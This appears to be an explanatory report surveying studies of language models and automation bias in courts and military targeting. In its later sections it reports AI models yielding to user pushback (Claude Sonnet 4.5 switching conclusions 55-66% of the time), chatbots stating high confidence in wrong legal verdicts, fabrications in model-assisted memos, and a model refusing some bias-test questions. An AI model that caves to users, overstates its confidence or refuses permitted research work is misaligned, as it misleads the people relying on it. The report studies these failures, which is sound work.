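A court's reasons justify the decision to the losing party and the public, and they give an appeal court something to review. *Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026), which tests GPT-5.4 on European human rights cases, treats sound reasoning as more important than correctly predicting the outcome, because reasoning gives courts their legitimacy in a democracy. Reasons are also supposed to restrain the judge who writes them. Katz and Zamir (2025), in *Law, Justice and Reason-Giving*, explain that writing reasons should encourage deliberation and that publishing them makes the judge accountable, although many decisions come with few reasons or none.

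There is some evidence that writing reasons restrains judges. Liu (2018), in *Does Reason Writing Reduce Decision Bias?*, gave Chinese judges a case and exposed some of them to information meant to turn them against the defendant. Those who had to write their reasons before deciding were significantly less affected by it. A compulsory pause had a similar effect, so part of the benefit may come from slowing down. The bias grew stronger when judges delegated the writing, as many judges do with their clerks. If delegating to a model works like delegating to a clerk, a judge who has a model draft the opinion loses this protection, even if every sentence is correct.

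A commander needs a model's reasons in order to judge whether a strike is proportionate. That judgment depends on estimates of civilian harm and military advantage, and each estimate is only as reliable as the evidence behind it. A model might write "low civilian presence" because a drone watched the building for two days, or because no report mentioned civilians. The commander needs to know which it was, how old the information is and whether anyone has tested the system in similar terrain. Probasco and colleagues add that predictions about people deserve more scrutiny than predictions based on well-understood physics, such as where a missile will land.

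Links from each claim to its source would partly help, because staff could open the drone footage. But the links would not show which reports the model ignored or why it gave one source more weight than another.

### Judges rationalise too

There is good evidence that human reasons are often rationalisations too. In *Justice Is Less Blind, and Less Legalistic, than We Thought* (Spamann and Klöhn, 2016), 31 US federal judges had 55 minutes to decide a war crimes appeal that depended on one point of law. Some judges read about a defendant who deeply regretted the violence, and others about one who ridiculed the tribunal. This difference was legally irrelevant, yet the rates at which judges upheld the two convictions differed by 45 percent. The precedent in the file had no detectable effect. In their written reasons, the judges discussed precedent and policy but never mentioned the defendant's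 character.

In *Reducing Sympathy Bias*, Katz tested 339 legal practitioners and found that sympathy swayed them in two of four cases, even when their written reasons did not mention the facts that had aroused it. *Legal Techniques for Rationalizing Biased Judicial Decisions* (Liu and Li, 2019) showed that Chinese judges may use various legal techniques to justify a biased result. But in *Law Matters -- Less Than We Thought*, Klerman and Spamann (2022) found no sign that sympathy swayed 61 federal judges who decided a car accident case.

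Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o the war crimes appeal to decide. When precedent favoured conviction and the defendant was sympathetic, the model upheld the conviction every time, while the judges did so 40% of the time. The defendant's character made no significant difference to the model's decisions, and a check on many other models largely confirmed the pattern. GPT-4o cited precedent in 99% of its short rationales, while the judges did so in 61% of theirs. None of the model's rationales contradicted its decision, but three judges reversed the conviction while giving reasons that supported upholding it.

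In this experiment, the model's stated reasons matched its behaviour better than the judges' reasons matched theirs. But nobody could have learned this from the rationales, which Posner and Saran found roughly equal in clarity and sophistication. Only a comparison of decisions about two different defendants showed who had been swayed by sympathy.

The reply therefore counts against treating a judicial opinion as a record of the judge's thinking, but it does less to justify relying on a model's reasons. A legal argument can be sound whatever led its author to adopt it, and an appeal court can review it on its merits. A model's legal argument can be checked in the same way, provided that someone reads the authorities. But courts and military staffs also use models to summarise and weigh evidence, and a reader who has not seen that evidence cannot judge the model's conclusion without knowing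 how the model reached it.

Human bias is also easier to anticipate than a model's. Lawyers know that judges may pity or dislike a party, and they can prepare for it. Few would suspect that a line of metadata could affect a model's answers, but one changed 1,531 answers in Young's experiment. Later litigants can also hold judges to their published reasons by quoting them. Nothing similar binds a model, and after an update its output may contradict an argument it produced a month earlier.

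Models are far easier to test than judges, which is a clear advantage. Anyone with access to a model can spend an afternoon having it decide the same appeal a hundred times with one fact altered, something no court could have a judge do.

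## How often do people follow wrong advice from a machine?

In experiments, people have followed a machine's wrong answer from about one time in twelve, among army cadets who could check the answer by looking at a picture, to four times in five, among people using an AI tool whose wrong answers sounded confident and plausible. Most of the careful measurements come from studies of simple algorithms that give a one-word verdict. Trials with real language models have mostly measured how fast and how well people work, so they provide less evidence about what happens when the model is wrong.

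### Friend or foe

In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) gave 9,000 adults in nine countries an aircraft identification task that requires no military knowledge. Participants used the taper of an aircraft's wings and the shapes of its wing tips and tail to decide whether it belonged to their own side or the enemy. They practised on five aircraft, with feedback, then classified ten more that were partly obscured, with a limit of seven or ten seconds for each.

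In most rounds, participants gave a first answer, received a suggestion, and could then change their answer. The suggestion came from either an "AI algorithm" or a human analyst. The researchers described this adviser either as extensively tested and trained or as still undergoing testing, and they decided at random whether the suggestion was right.

In the version published in 2024, Horowitz and Kahn report that people with the least experience of AI were slightly more likely to reject the algorithm's advice. People with a little knowledge relied on it too much, and this tendency levelled off among those with the strongest background in AI. They compare the pattern to the Dunning–Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate their grasp of it.

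Participants at the top of that curve knew less about AI than their scores might suggest. Only 25 of the 9,000 participants answered the study's questions about AI correctly, and those questions made up a fifth of the score for AI background. The rest of the score came from people's experience with AI tools and how much they had heard about AI. The participants who resisted bad advice had therefore mostly used AI a good deal, but few could have explained how it works.

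### Cadets and civilians

In May 2025, Horowitz and Kahn worked with Laura Resnick Samotin of the US Military Academy at West Point to repeat the task. They compared 236 cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They used only the five easier rounds, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to work out the right answer. They then sorted each response to the algorithm's advice into one of four outcomes.

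| Outcome | Algorithm's advice | Participant | Civilians (1,592 trials) | Cadets (516 trials) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Automation bias | Wrong | Switched to it | 9.0% | 3.9% |
| Correct rejection | Wrong | Did not switch | about 41% | about 46% |
| Algorithm aversion | Right | Did not switch | 45.1% | 44.4% |
| Correct use | Right | Switched to it | about 5% | about 6% |

The figures for correct rejection and correct use are estimates that assume half the advice was wrong, as the study's design implies. Together, these two outcomes made up 45.9% of the civilians' trials and 51.7% of the cadets'.

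The 9.0% and 3.9% are shares of all these trials, including those in which the algorithm was right, so they understate how often people follow wrong advice. Kahn and colleagues also analysed the wrong advice separately, adjusting for age, sex, AI background, trust in AI and accuracy in practice. They found that civilians followed wrong advice 18.2% of the time and cadets 8.3%.

The reported rates of algorithm aversion are probably much too high, because participants counted as following the advice only if they switched to it. Someone who had already identified the aircraft correctly, and then received the same answer from the algorithm, had no reason to switch. Kahn and colleagues describe selecting cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but their totals suggest that the table covers more than that. With five easier rounds each and algorithmic advice in four of the nine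 conditions, 702 civilians would produce about 1,560 trials and 236 cadets about 524. The table's totals are so close to these that it seems to include every such trial, whether or not the algorithm disagreed with the participant. If so, much of the "aversion" is agreement, and the table cannot support the paper's conclusion that people discount good advice more often than they accept bad advice.

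The same problem affects the trials with wrong advice, since a participant who was wrong from the start and stayed wrong would count as a correct rejection. This would make the civilians look better than they were, because they got only 52% of the practice aircraft right, barely better than chance, while the cadets got 77%. Fewer civilians started with a right answer, yet they abandoned it more often. The cadets' advantage is therefore probably real and may be larger than the table shows.

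Civilians switched in 12.1% of cases after advice from the algorithm and 11.1% after advice from the human analyst. For cadets, the figures were 6.5% and 6.1%. Neither difference was statistically significant, so the experiment may partly measure a readiness to take advice from anyone, not just from machines.

Cadets switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was well tested and 4.6% when it was not, whereas the matched civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues take this as a sign of calibrated trust. Relying more on well-tested advisers is sensible, but it could not help the cadets here because the researchers made those advisers wrong as often as untested ones. A chatbot's own confidence is not a dependable substitute for a testing record. *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?* (2026) describes chatbots giving wrong verdicts on Indian contract law while rating their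 confidence at nine or more out of ten.

The comparison has several limits. The civilians took part in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, by which time AI had become far more familiar. Kahn and colleagues reply, correctly, that identifying an aircraft from its wings is no easier than it was, but people's attitudes to the adviser may have changed. The cadets were volunteers who earned a small amount of course credit, 72% of them were men (against 43% of the civilians), and the finding about their automation bias is based on only 20 errors. They were also students answering a survey, not officers in combat. The design could not measure errors of omission, in which people miss something because the machine raised no alarm.

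The advice was a verdict labelled as an algorithm's, with no argument attached. It did not come from a chatbot or any other language model, although Defense One's *West Pointers can be trained to better evaluate, appreciate AI, study finds* (2026) describes the cadets as less likely to trust "a mistaken chatbot". Horowitz told the outlet that the cadets' training is "probably not representative of the average military right now". The experiment also does not isolate the effect of that training, because West Point selects its students and they were better at the task to begin with.

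### Judging a defendant after seeing the machine's verdict

In the aircraft experiments, everyone answered before seeing the advice. In many real systems, the official sees the machine's assessment first and then confirms or changes it. *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process* (Agudo, Liberal and colleagues, 2024) tested what difference the order makes.

Researchers recruited 150 people in Spain to judge three criminal cases. Each case came with seven witness statements that pointed towards either guilt or innocence, two of them less clearly than the rest. A fictitious AI system rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the witness statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third. Half the participants saw the rating before giving their own judgement, and the other half judged first.

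In the third case, 66.2% of those who judged first got the answer right, compared with 36.8% of those who had already seen the wrong rating.

Only 25 of the 150 people (16.7%) accepted the machine's wrong rating. Many of the others rejected it but still failed to reach the right answer, for instance by choosing "medium" when the witnesses pointed clearly one way. Counting only outright acceptance therefore misses much of the harm. A judge who softens a correct view because a model disagrees has not obviously deferred to it, and a record of overrides would not show the model's influence.

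Most participants who judged first reached the right answer by themselves, but the machine's error still damaged their final decisions. After they saw the wrong rating and had to confirm or modify it, 43.2% gave the right answer, which was not significantly better than the 34.2% among people who had seen the rating from the start. Having people judge first is therefore at best a partial remedy.

A second experiment with 260 Spanish speakers, mostly from Mexico and Spain, used nine cases, clearer witness statements and a scale of guilt from 0 to 100. The system's rating was wrong in three of the cases. When the witnesses pointed to innocence, people who judged before seeing the wrong rating put guilt at 18.1 on average, while those who had already seen it put guilt at 28.2. When the witnesses pointed to guilt, the averages were 79.8 and 70.8 respectively. The wrong rating moved people by nine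 or ten points even though the researchers had deliberately made the cases easy. About a fifth to a quarter of each group endorsed at least one of the three wrong ratings.

Correct ratings helped in the first experiment, where 63.2% of people who saw them first got both cases right, compared with 35.1% of those who judged alone. In the larger experiment, this benefit was not significant, but wrong ratings still did harm.

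Agreement is much higher outside the laboratory. Agudo and colleagues cite reports that Catalan officials depart from RisCanvi, a tool that rates prisoners' risk of reoffending, only 3.2% of the time, although just 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk go on to reoffend. Officials may be rubber-stamping the ratings, but these figures aren't enough to show it, because the 3.2% covers every rating and the 18% covers only prisoners rated high risk. If the tool rates most prisoners as low risk and most of them don't reoffend, officials could agree with nearly all its ratings for good reason.

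People may also defer selectively. Agudo and colleagues describe an experiment by Green and Chen in which participants followed an algorithm more readily when it rated black defendants as high risk or white defendants as low risk. An average rate of deference can hide this, because someone who often overrides a tool may still accept errors that match their prejudices.

### Soldiers who distrust the machine

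The best evidence against widespread automation bias in the military comes from two experiments with 2,015 Israeli military personnel, described in *Black Box Warfare* (2026) by Ryan Shandler, Michael Gross and Yahli Shereshevsky. According to the abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), the researchers rebuilt the interface of a real targeting system and found "strong evidence of algorithmic aversion". Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the system. The gap was widest when the strike would cause heavy collateral damage, and it disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

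This study is much closer to real targeting than pictures of aircraft are, and it counts against the common assumption that soldiers approve whatever a computer proposes. But it doesn't measure how often they accept a wrong target. It compares how soldiers respond to recommendations from a machine and from a human, so they could trust the machine less than an intelligence officer and still trust it too much. Their caution is algorithm aversion in the strict sense only if the system's recommendations were at least as good as the officers'. Shereshevsky warns that this is a single study with clear limitations.

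It is also unclear whether the extra information helped. The researchers interpret people's greater willingness to approve a strike as a sign that they evaluated the recommendations more thoughtfully, but it is an improvement only if the strike is justified. In an experiment in which people answered factual questions with ChatGPT's help, *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) found that explanations made people rely more on its answers, whether they were right or wrong. Links to sources increased reliance on right answers and reduced it on wrong ones. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, which suggests that they read explanations and can use flaws in them to spot errors.

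Other military research points towards scepticism but measures it less directly. Lushenko (2026), in *AI, trust, and the war room*, surveyed officers at the US Army and Naval War Colleges in October 2023 about hypothetical AI systems for high-level strategy. They trusted a system more if it served non-lethal purposes, was precise, left humans some control and was subject to international oversight. Lushenko takes this as evidence against the claim that service members defer uncritically. But officers who describe sensible conditions for trust in a survey may not apply them when they are tired or under pressure.

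The Australian Army Research Centre's *Do AI-enabled decision support systems improve ethical choices on the battlefield?* reports on experiments that recorded what people did in realistic simulations of decisions about lethal force. The findings suggest that people may sometimes give a decision support system's information no weight, although most researchers in the field assume that they always give it some.

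### Lawyers and judges with real language models

Most experiments on legal work have used law students. In the earliest, *Lawyering in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (Choi, Monahan and Schwarcz, 2024), students completed realistic tasks with or without GPT-4 and were graded blind. Students with GPT-4 worked much faster, but the quality of their analysis improved only slightly and inconsistently.

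The trial in *AI-Powered Lawyering* comes closer to measuring deference. Students completed six tasks with OpenAI's reasoning model o1-preview, with Vincent AI, which searches legal sources before it answers, or with no AI. Both tools made the work significantly better. However, AI World's *Legal AI past the productivity question* (2026) reports that students who used o1-preview handed in work with new fabrications, while those who used Vincent AI produced about as many as students without AI. Any fabrication in a finished memo is one the student failed to catch. The trial shows that work can be better overall and still contain more fabrications, though o1-preview is now an old model and its error rate is a poor guide to how often current models make errors.

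A 2026 trial at the University of Minnesota examined whether using AI early in a task weakens a lawyer's own understanding. About 100 students worked on an unfamiliar area of property law, and half of them used Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro to synthesise five sources into a memo. Both groups then answered questions on the law and applied it to a client's problem without AI. Midwest Frontier AI's *Does AI Erode Legal Reasoning?*, by a consultant who had commented on a draft of the study, reports that the students who had started with Gemini understood the law no worse than the others and applied it better. Law360's *In Study, AI Helped Law Students Without Hurting Reasoning* reports that AI use improved overall performance by nearly 60%.

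In the last stage, everyone had 20 minutes to revise their application memo with Gemini. Many memos got slightly worse, and the strongest students' memos were the most likely to do so. These students had already reasoned the problem through, and some apparently let the model replace good work with more average work. Similarly, in the defendants' cases, people who had judged correctly alone did worse after seeing the machine's advice. The time limit may be partly responsible, and the researchers advise lawyers not to use AI when they are rushed or tired.

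*Courts of Tomorrow* (Mehmood, Goessmann and Ash, 2026) reports the only large trial with serving judges, which involved 1,559 trial judges in Pakistan, about half the country's total. The researchers built JudgeGPT, a chatbot that runs on OpenAI's GPT-4 models and draws on about 129,000 Pakistani judgments and statutes. A random 1,197 judges received it with training in its use, 180 received it with a general course on law and technology, and 182 took only the general course. In a district with a typical share of trained users, courts resolved an estimated 6.3% more cases a year. Appeals fell slightly, and the measured quality of written judgments rose a little.

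Those results make widespread disaster unlikely, but they would not reveal judges deferring to the tool in ways that nobody noticed. Litigants appeal against mistakes they notice and can afford to contest, and both sides may miss a plausible misstatement of the law. The researchers assessed quality by having a GPT model compare each judge's opinions from before and after the trial. Its preferences matched those of two Pakistani lawyers 70.6% of the time, about as often as the lawyers agreed with each other (73.0%). But a lawyer or a model that reads only the opinion cannot tell whether the judge overlooked evidence in the file. Trained judges did ask fewer open-ended legal questions and used the tool more to improve their own text, where mistakes are easier to see.

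The highest estimate of deference to AI comes from Steven Shaw and Gideon Nave of the Wharton School, who found that users accept a wrong but confident and plausible answer 80% of the time (reported in Abioye, 2026, *Cognitive surrender*). This is nearly ten times the cadets' rate. Much of the difference may come from study design, since the cadets had to commit to an answer before they saw any advice and had a guide for checking it. A lawyer who asks a chatbot about an unfamiliar statute has neither an earlier answer nor a guide, and so is closer to Shaw and Nave's users.

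People without legal training may be at particular risk. *Objection Overruled!* (Schneiders, Seabrooke and colleagues, 2024) found that lay people were more willing to act on a language model's legal advice than on a lawyer's when they did not know the source. In a further experiment, participants could tell the two apart better than chance. Because the experiments did not plant errors in the advice, they show only a preference, but a preference for the model's style would apply equally when the model is wrong.

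Nobody has a reliable figure for how often lawyers or officers follow a language model's wrong advice, because it is hard to measure. When a machine's advice is a single label, such as "friend" or "enemy", it is easy to count how often people accept a wrong one. But a language model's memo may contain thirty claims, of which the reader accepts some, rewords others and half-believes the rest. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) identifies conversation, complex text and versatility as the features that make the older methods of measurement fail.

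### Why better systems can make people less careful

People tend to miss more of a machine's mistakes when it rarely makes them. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, quoted by Kahn and colleagues, found that participants made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was "constantly highly accurate" than with one whose accuracy varied. This is probably because people stop checking when they never find mistakes. But the comparison is between steady and varying accuracy, so some of the effect may come from people staying more alert when accuracy varies.

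People can become more complacent and still make fewer mistakes if the system is better. Suppose a system makes ten errors in a hundred answers and its user catches six, so four get through. With a better system that makes one error in a hundred, only one gets through even if the user catches none. Relying on a good system can be the right choice, and in a 2026 laboratory experiment by USAARL, the US Army's aeromedical research laboratory, people who used an automated aid more performed better. The remaining error is still dangerous because it follows a long run of correct answers and probably looks just like them, and by then the user is out of practice at checking. Whether human review still helps at that point depends on how good the reviewer is compared with the machine.

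People who notice a machine's mistake may instead trust it too little. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) showed that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human forecaster after seeing both make the same mistake, even when they have watched the algorithm outperform the human. Trust in a system therefore depends partly on which of its errors people notice. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a case may stop using it even for tasks it does well, while a colleague who has missed several invented cases continues to trust it.

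The Patriot friendly-fire incidents of 2003 fit the research on complacency, but the crews were not simply careless. In a brief for CSET, Kahn and colleagues trace automation bias to the user, the technical design and the organisation. An operator who followed the Army's guidance, with automatic engagement as the default, would have deferred to the system whatever their own inclinations, and no test of individual judgement would have predicted that deference.

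On the USS Vincennes in 1988, the system was right about Iran Air Flight 655, but the crew acted on the opposite belief. They were under extreme stress, thought they were about to be attacked and had minutes to decide. Experiments on algorithm aversion reproduce almost none of those conditions. Neither the Vincennes accident nor the Patriot one shows how common its error is, because investigators study the shots that crews fired and hear much less about those they rightly held back. The two cases also suggest opposite lessons. An order to trust the system might have saved the passengers of Flight 655, but the Patriot crews were already working under something close to that order.

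## How reliable are language models on legal questions?

When the law supplies a clear rule, recent language models apply it more consistently than judges do, and GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro made no mistakes in one experiment. Models are less dependable on questions that divide lawyers. Their answers to these questions can change with the order of the evidence, the wording of the question or the skill of the advocate, and often nobody can show which answer was right. Most of the tests give the model a short summary of the facts, so they don't measure how well it finds facts in a real file. They also don't measure how often models invent cases, though invented cases have appeared in real court filings.

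### Law against sympathy

Posner and Saran gave GPT-4o a war crimes appeal that 31 federal judges had decided in an earlier experiment. GPT-4o's decisions depended on precedent and not on sympathy for the defendant, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students in the original experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

In *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, Posner and Saran tried to make GPT-4o rule more like a judge by telling it to consider sympathy and by asking it to predict how a panel of judges would rule. Even the answers that mentioned the sympathetic facts treated them as legally irrelevant.

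Posner and Saran see the model's tendency to decide like a student as a weakness. If experienced judges are better at the job than students, the model is missing something, perhaps a sense of when precedent would lead to an unjust result. That premise is open to doubt, because students, unlike judges, have examiners who reward them for applying the rule. The two groups may therefore decide differently because of incentives as much as wisdom.

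Their 2026 follow-up used newer models and a drier question. It reused Klerman and Spamann's car accident case, in which a judge in one state must decide which of two other states' laws governs the claim. Some participants applied a fixed rule and others a looser standard. Human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes got the facts or the law wrong, while the AI models made no mistakes, according to the University of Chicago Law School's *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?* GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro followed the law under both the rule and the standard. But the study counted any departure from the law as an error. A loose standard gives judges some discretion, so a few of the decisions counted as errors may have been legitimate choices.

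In *Law, Justice, and Artificial Intelligence*, Katz and Zamir (2026) studied what happens when a legal rule conflicts with a just result. In six experiments on short invented cases, with about 50,000 decisions in all, they compared GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash with lay people and legal professionals, including judges. People balanced the rule against the injustice, but the models largely ignored justice when told to follow the law and disregarded the rules when told to decide by what was just. Asking for reasons or supplying precedents affected people but had little effect on the models.

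Katz and Zamir had slightly more success than Posner and Saran in making the models less rigid. Prompts to consider sympathy for a litigant, or to predict what judges would decide, helped somewhat, but the models remained far more rigid than people. Whoever writes the prompt therefore largely does the balancing that a judge would do case by case. A court that put "follow the law" into its tool's instructions would rule out exceptions in advance, even in cases nobody had foreseen.

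### Consistency and bias

Rigid models are also consistent. Katz and Zamir found far less random variation in the models' decisions than in people's, so two litigants with identical cases would be more likely to get the same result. They consider this generally a virtue, but one with drawbacks. For instance, a model's misreading of a statute could do more damage than a single judge's, because it could affect every court that uses the model.

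Status also seems to affect models less than it affects people. In *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support*, Liu (2026) gave five models pairs of cases that differed in one legally irrelevant detail. The models were ChatGPT 5 Instant, ChatGPT 5 Thinking, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Claude Sonnet 4. Claude Sonnet 4 refused to answer some of the questions.

| Detail that changed | Effect on people | Effect on the models |
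| --- | --- | --- |
| A prestigious company, not an ordinary one, discriminated against staff | 3 times the damages | 1.6 to 3 times the damages |
| The embezzler was a doctor, not a receptionist | 8 months more in prison | Between 3 months less and 13 months more |
| The expert witness came from Ohio State, not Yale | Death sentence 1.5 points likelier on a ten-point scale | 0.1 to 0.6 points likelier |
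| A classmate broke a student's iPad | Student's moral character rated 0.5 points higher on a nine-point scale | 0.5 to 1.9 points higher |

The models did better than people on most measures of prestige, but most of them showed a stronger tendency than people did to see victims as more moral. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from earlier studies with different cases, and Liu averaged only about ten answers per model for each version. Individual answers also varied widely, which matters because a litigant would get a single answer, not the average. In the discrimination case, ChatGPT 5 Thinking's awards ranged from $8 million to $35 million, and Gemini 2.5 Flash's from $20 million to $325 million.

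Consistency also depends on how open the question is. Suttle describes work by Blair-Stanek and Van Durme, who found that the same models often reached different conclusions on hard legal questions when given the same facts and law.

### The order of the evidence

In a trial, procedure decides which side presents its evidence first, but a chatbot user can paste documents in any order. *Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the order of evidence affects how language models judge guilt. It used six simplified Polish criminal cases, each with one block of incriminating evidence and one of exonerating evidence. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 read the blocks in a random order and rated the probability of guilt from 1 to 10. In about half the runs, the model also had to rate it after the first block. Each model produced 720 final ratings, which the researchers compared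 with 715 that an earlier study had collected from Polish judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and lay people.

The table shows how much higher the average final rating was when the incriminating evidence came last.

| | One rating, at the end | Extra rating halfway through |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 1.23 points | 1.80 points |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.23 points | 0.60 points |
| People | 0.84 points | 1.77 points |

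GPT-4o was at least as sensitive to the order of the evidence as people were, and GPT-5.2 was much less so. The extra rating raised GPT-4o's final ratings by at least 0.7 points whichever block came last, so a system that screens a case before judging it could reach a harsher view of the same evidence. The extra rating changed GPT-5.2's final ratings only when the incriminating evidence came last, by about a third of a point.

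Bessis and colleagues tried to remove the effect of order by changing the instructions. Telling GPT-4o to reason carefully and take its time reduced the effect by about 0.3 points. Telling it to act as a legal expert, or to be ready to justify its rating, made no reliable difference. In every trial the models had to reply with only a number, so the experiment doesn't show how they would perform if they wrote out an analysis first.

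### The better advocate wins more often

A judge should be open to argument without simply siding with whoever argues best. Suttle and Lillis (2026), in *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models*, tested how far models meet that standard. They used 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. In each, at least one judge had dissented, which they took as a sign that competent lawyers could disagree. Four models (GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) wrote arguments for both sides, and twenty models or versions of models then acted as judges.

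The researchers assigned the advocates to sides at random. If the quality of the argument made no difference, each advocate would therefore win about half the time. For any two advocates, Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from an even split as

$$p_2 = \frac{|m_1 - m_2|}{2n}$$

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins, and n is the number of contests between them. The value of p₂ is 0 when they win equally often, 0.25 when one wins 75 contests out of 100, and 0.5 when one always wins.

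All 20 judges favoured the stronger advocates, who won between 58% and about 70% of their contests on average. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90%, depending on the judge. The leading commercial models, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.1, were among the less persuadable judges, siding with the stronger advocate in 66% to 79% of these contests.

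This is not necessarily a fault, because a good advocate may win by finding better legal points. The study contains some evidence that this happened. When the researchers set two copies of an advocate model against each other and gave only one a summary of the arguments from the real case, that copy won more often in all eight match-ups, though mostly by small margins. It is also hard to say which arguments are better. Two law graduates compared 180 pairs of arguments and agreed on only 100 of them. Neither ranked GPT-4o last, although the model judges consistently found it the least persuasive.

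The Irish Times' *AI ‘judges’ can be ‘very persuadable’, study finds* reports the researchers' concern that people with better lawyers, or more powerful AI advocates, would have a systematic advantage before AI judges. Such people presumably have an advantage before human judges too. Suttle acknowledges that nobody knows whether the models are more persuadable than human judges, because finding out would require experiments on judges.

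A low persuadability score can also hide a worse problem, which is inconsistency. GPT-5-nano, on its minimal reasoning setting, seemed the least persuadable judge, but it changed its decision 58% of the time when the researchers reversed the order of the parties and their arguments, making it no more consistent than a coin toss.

For the leading commercial models, reversing the order changed between 11% and 18% of decisions. Some of these changes are ordinary variation between runs. With a small reasoning budget and no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual answer 89% of the time, so two identical runs would disagree at least 11% of the time, about as often as reversing the order changed its decision. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual answer at least 95% of the time, but reversing the order changed 16% to 18% of its decisions, so order does seem to have affected them.

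Claude Sonnet 4.5 also often changed its conclusion when a user argued against it. When researchers showed it an argument against its original conclusion without mentioning that conclusion, it switched sides 11% to 18% of the time. When they presented the same kind of argument as a reply to its earlier answer, it switched 55% to 66% of the time. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro switched in at most 11% of such conversations. A judge who got Claude to change its answer by arguing against it would therefore have learned little about whether the original answer was right.

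### Asking a chatbot what words mean

Judge Kevin Newsom proposed a narrower role for language models in Snell v. United Specialty Insurance, the 2024 trampoline case. American courts often give the words of a statute or contract their ordinary meaning, and Newsom could not find a clear test for "landscaping" in the dictionaries. He reasoned that models trained on millions of real texts might show how ordinary people use the word. The outcome did not depend on what "landscaping" means.

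At a 2025 event at Harvard Law School, Newsom said that judges should not ask ChatGPT to answer the question a case presents. He would ask it what "landscaping" usually means and then decide for himself whether a trampoline qualifies. His law clerk, Alana Frederick, defended the approach, arguing that ordinary meaning is an empirical matter. She said a model that predicts how people use language is useful if it has learned from good data about how people understand language.

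Developers tune commercial chatbots to give particular kinds of answer, so the answers reflect that tuning as well as ordinary usage. In The Verge's *All rise for JudgeGPT* (2026), Daniel Ho of Stanford's RegLab says it is a mistake to treat ChatGPT or Claude as "a lookup engine for American English".

Experiments support Ho's doubts. Carissa Chen, who presented her work at the Harvard event, put 100 questions of historical interpretation to 16 commercial models, in more than 800,000 queries. The same product could give a different answer a few months later. Adding an irrelevant remark, such as "Red is the best color in the world", could also change a model's answer when asked whether a tomato is a vegetable. *Not ready for the bench* (2025) reports that changing a question's format could greatly change a model's conclusion, and that the models' answers correlated only weakly or moderately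 with human judgements. *Generative Misinterpretation* (Grimmelman, Sobel and Stein, 2026) concludes that language models are not yet fit for use in judges' chambers.

A more recent study from Duke University, with more favorable results, tested whether chatbots agree with people about what is "reasonable", a standard that courts apply in cases ranging from accidents to landlord disputes. Duke Today's *Can AI Judge What’s “Reasonable”?* (2026) reports that the chatbots did well in some areas but showed worrying trends in others.

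Chen sees one use for models that give unstable answers. Agreement among many models across many wordings, as on whether a car is a vehicle, may show that a word's meaning is clear. Judges seldom need help with such questions, but the test might show when a party is wrongly claiming that a plain word is ambiguous. Models are least likely to agree on borderline cases such as Newsom's trampoline.

### What would a correct answer be?

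Researchers need an answer key to measure accuracy, and they can write one for settled law, where models do well against experts. Professors from 14 US law schools answered 40 questions of the kind first-year students ask about contracts, then compared their answers with ones from Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM without knowing who had written each one. They chose the AI answer as more useful to students 75% of the time, according to a Reuters report reproduced in UCLA Faculty Association's *Straws in the Wind* (2026). This is strong evidence that the models can explain basic contract law, but much weaker evidence of how well they handle disputes in which two contract lawyers would advise their clients differently.

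When an appeal court is split, the dissent shows that a competent judge would have decided for the other side. A model that agrees with the majority has predicted the result, but that does not make it better at law than the dissenting judge. Suttle and Lillis therefore did not score their models for accuracy.

Sentencing decisions also can't be checked against known correct answers. Gazal (2026), in *Evaluating Large Language Models as Judicial Decision-Makers*, compared GPT, Gemini and Claude with 123 retired judges on two fictional cases, one of rape and one of violence. The models' sentences varied much less than the judges' and were closer to the judges' average than the judges' own sentences were. Gazal treats that average as a minimal benchmark and argues that models that come closer to it than the judges do are also closer to any plausible correct sentence.

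A model can be closer than individual judges to the judges' average sentence and still be further from the correct one. Suppose three judges impose four, six and eight years, and a model always imposes five. The model is one year away from the judges' average of six, while the judges are 1.3 years away from it on average. If the correct sentence is eight years, however, the model is three years out and the judges are only two years out on average. If the correct sentence is four years, the model does better than the judges. The study is good evidence that models could make sentences more equal, but it cannot show whether those sentences would be too harsh or too lenient.

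Even a perfect measurement of ordinary meaning might not settle what the law is. Pruss and Allen, in *Against AI Jurisprudence* (2025), object that a model at best predicts the combined opinions of many people, including their biases, and that courts would be replacing a judge's decision about the law with this prediction. Their objection is strongest when a model supplies the ruling. It is weaker against Newsom's proposal, because he would treat the model's answer as one piece of evidence, much as judges treat dictionaries.

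### Do the findings hold for newer models?

Nobody appears to have repeated these experiments on the leading models of late 2026, but some of the findings have a follow-up on models from late 2025 or early 2026.

| Finding | Models first tested | Later test |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Model follows the law regardless of sympathy | GPT-4o | Same pattern in GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, with a different case |
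| Model applies either law or justice and does not balance them | GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash | None known |
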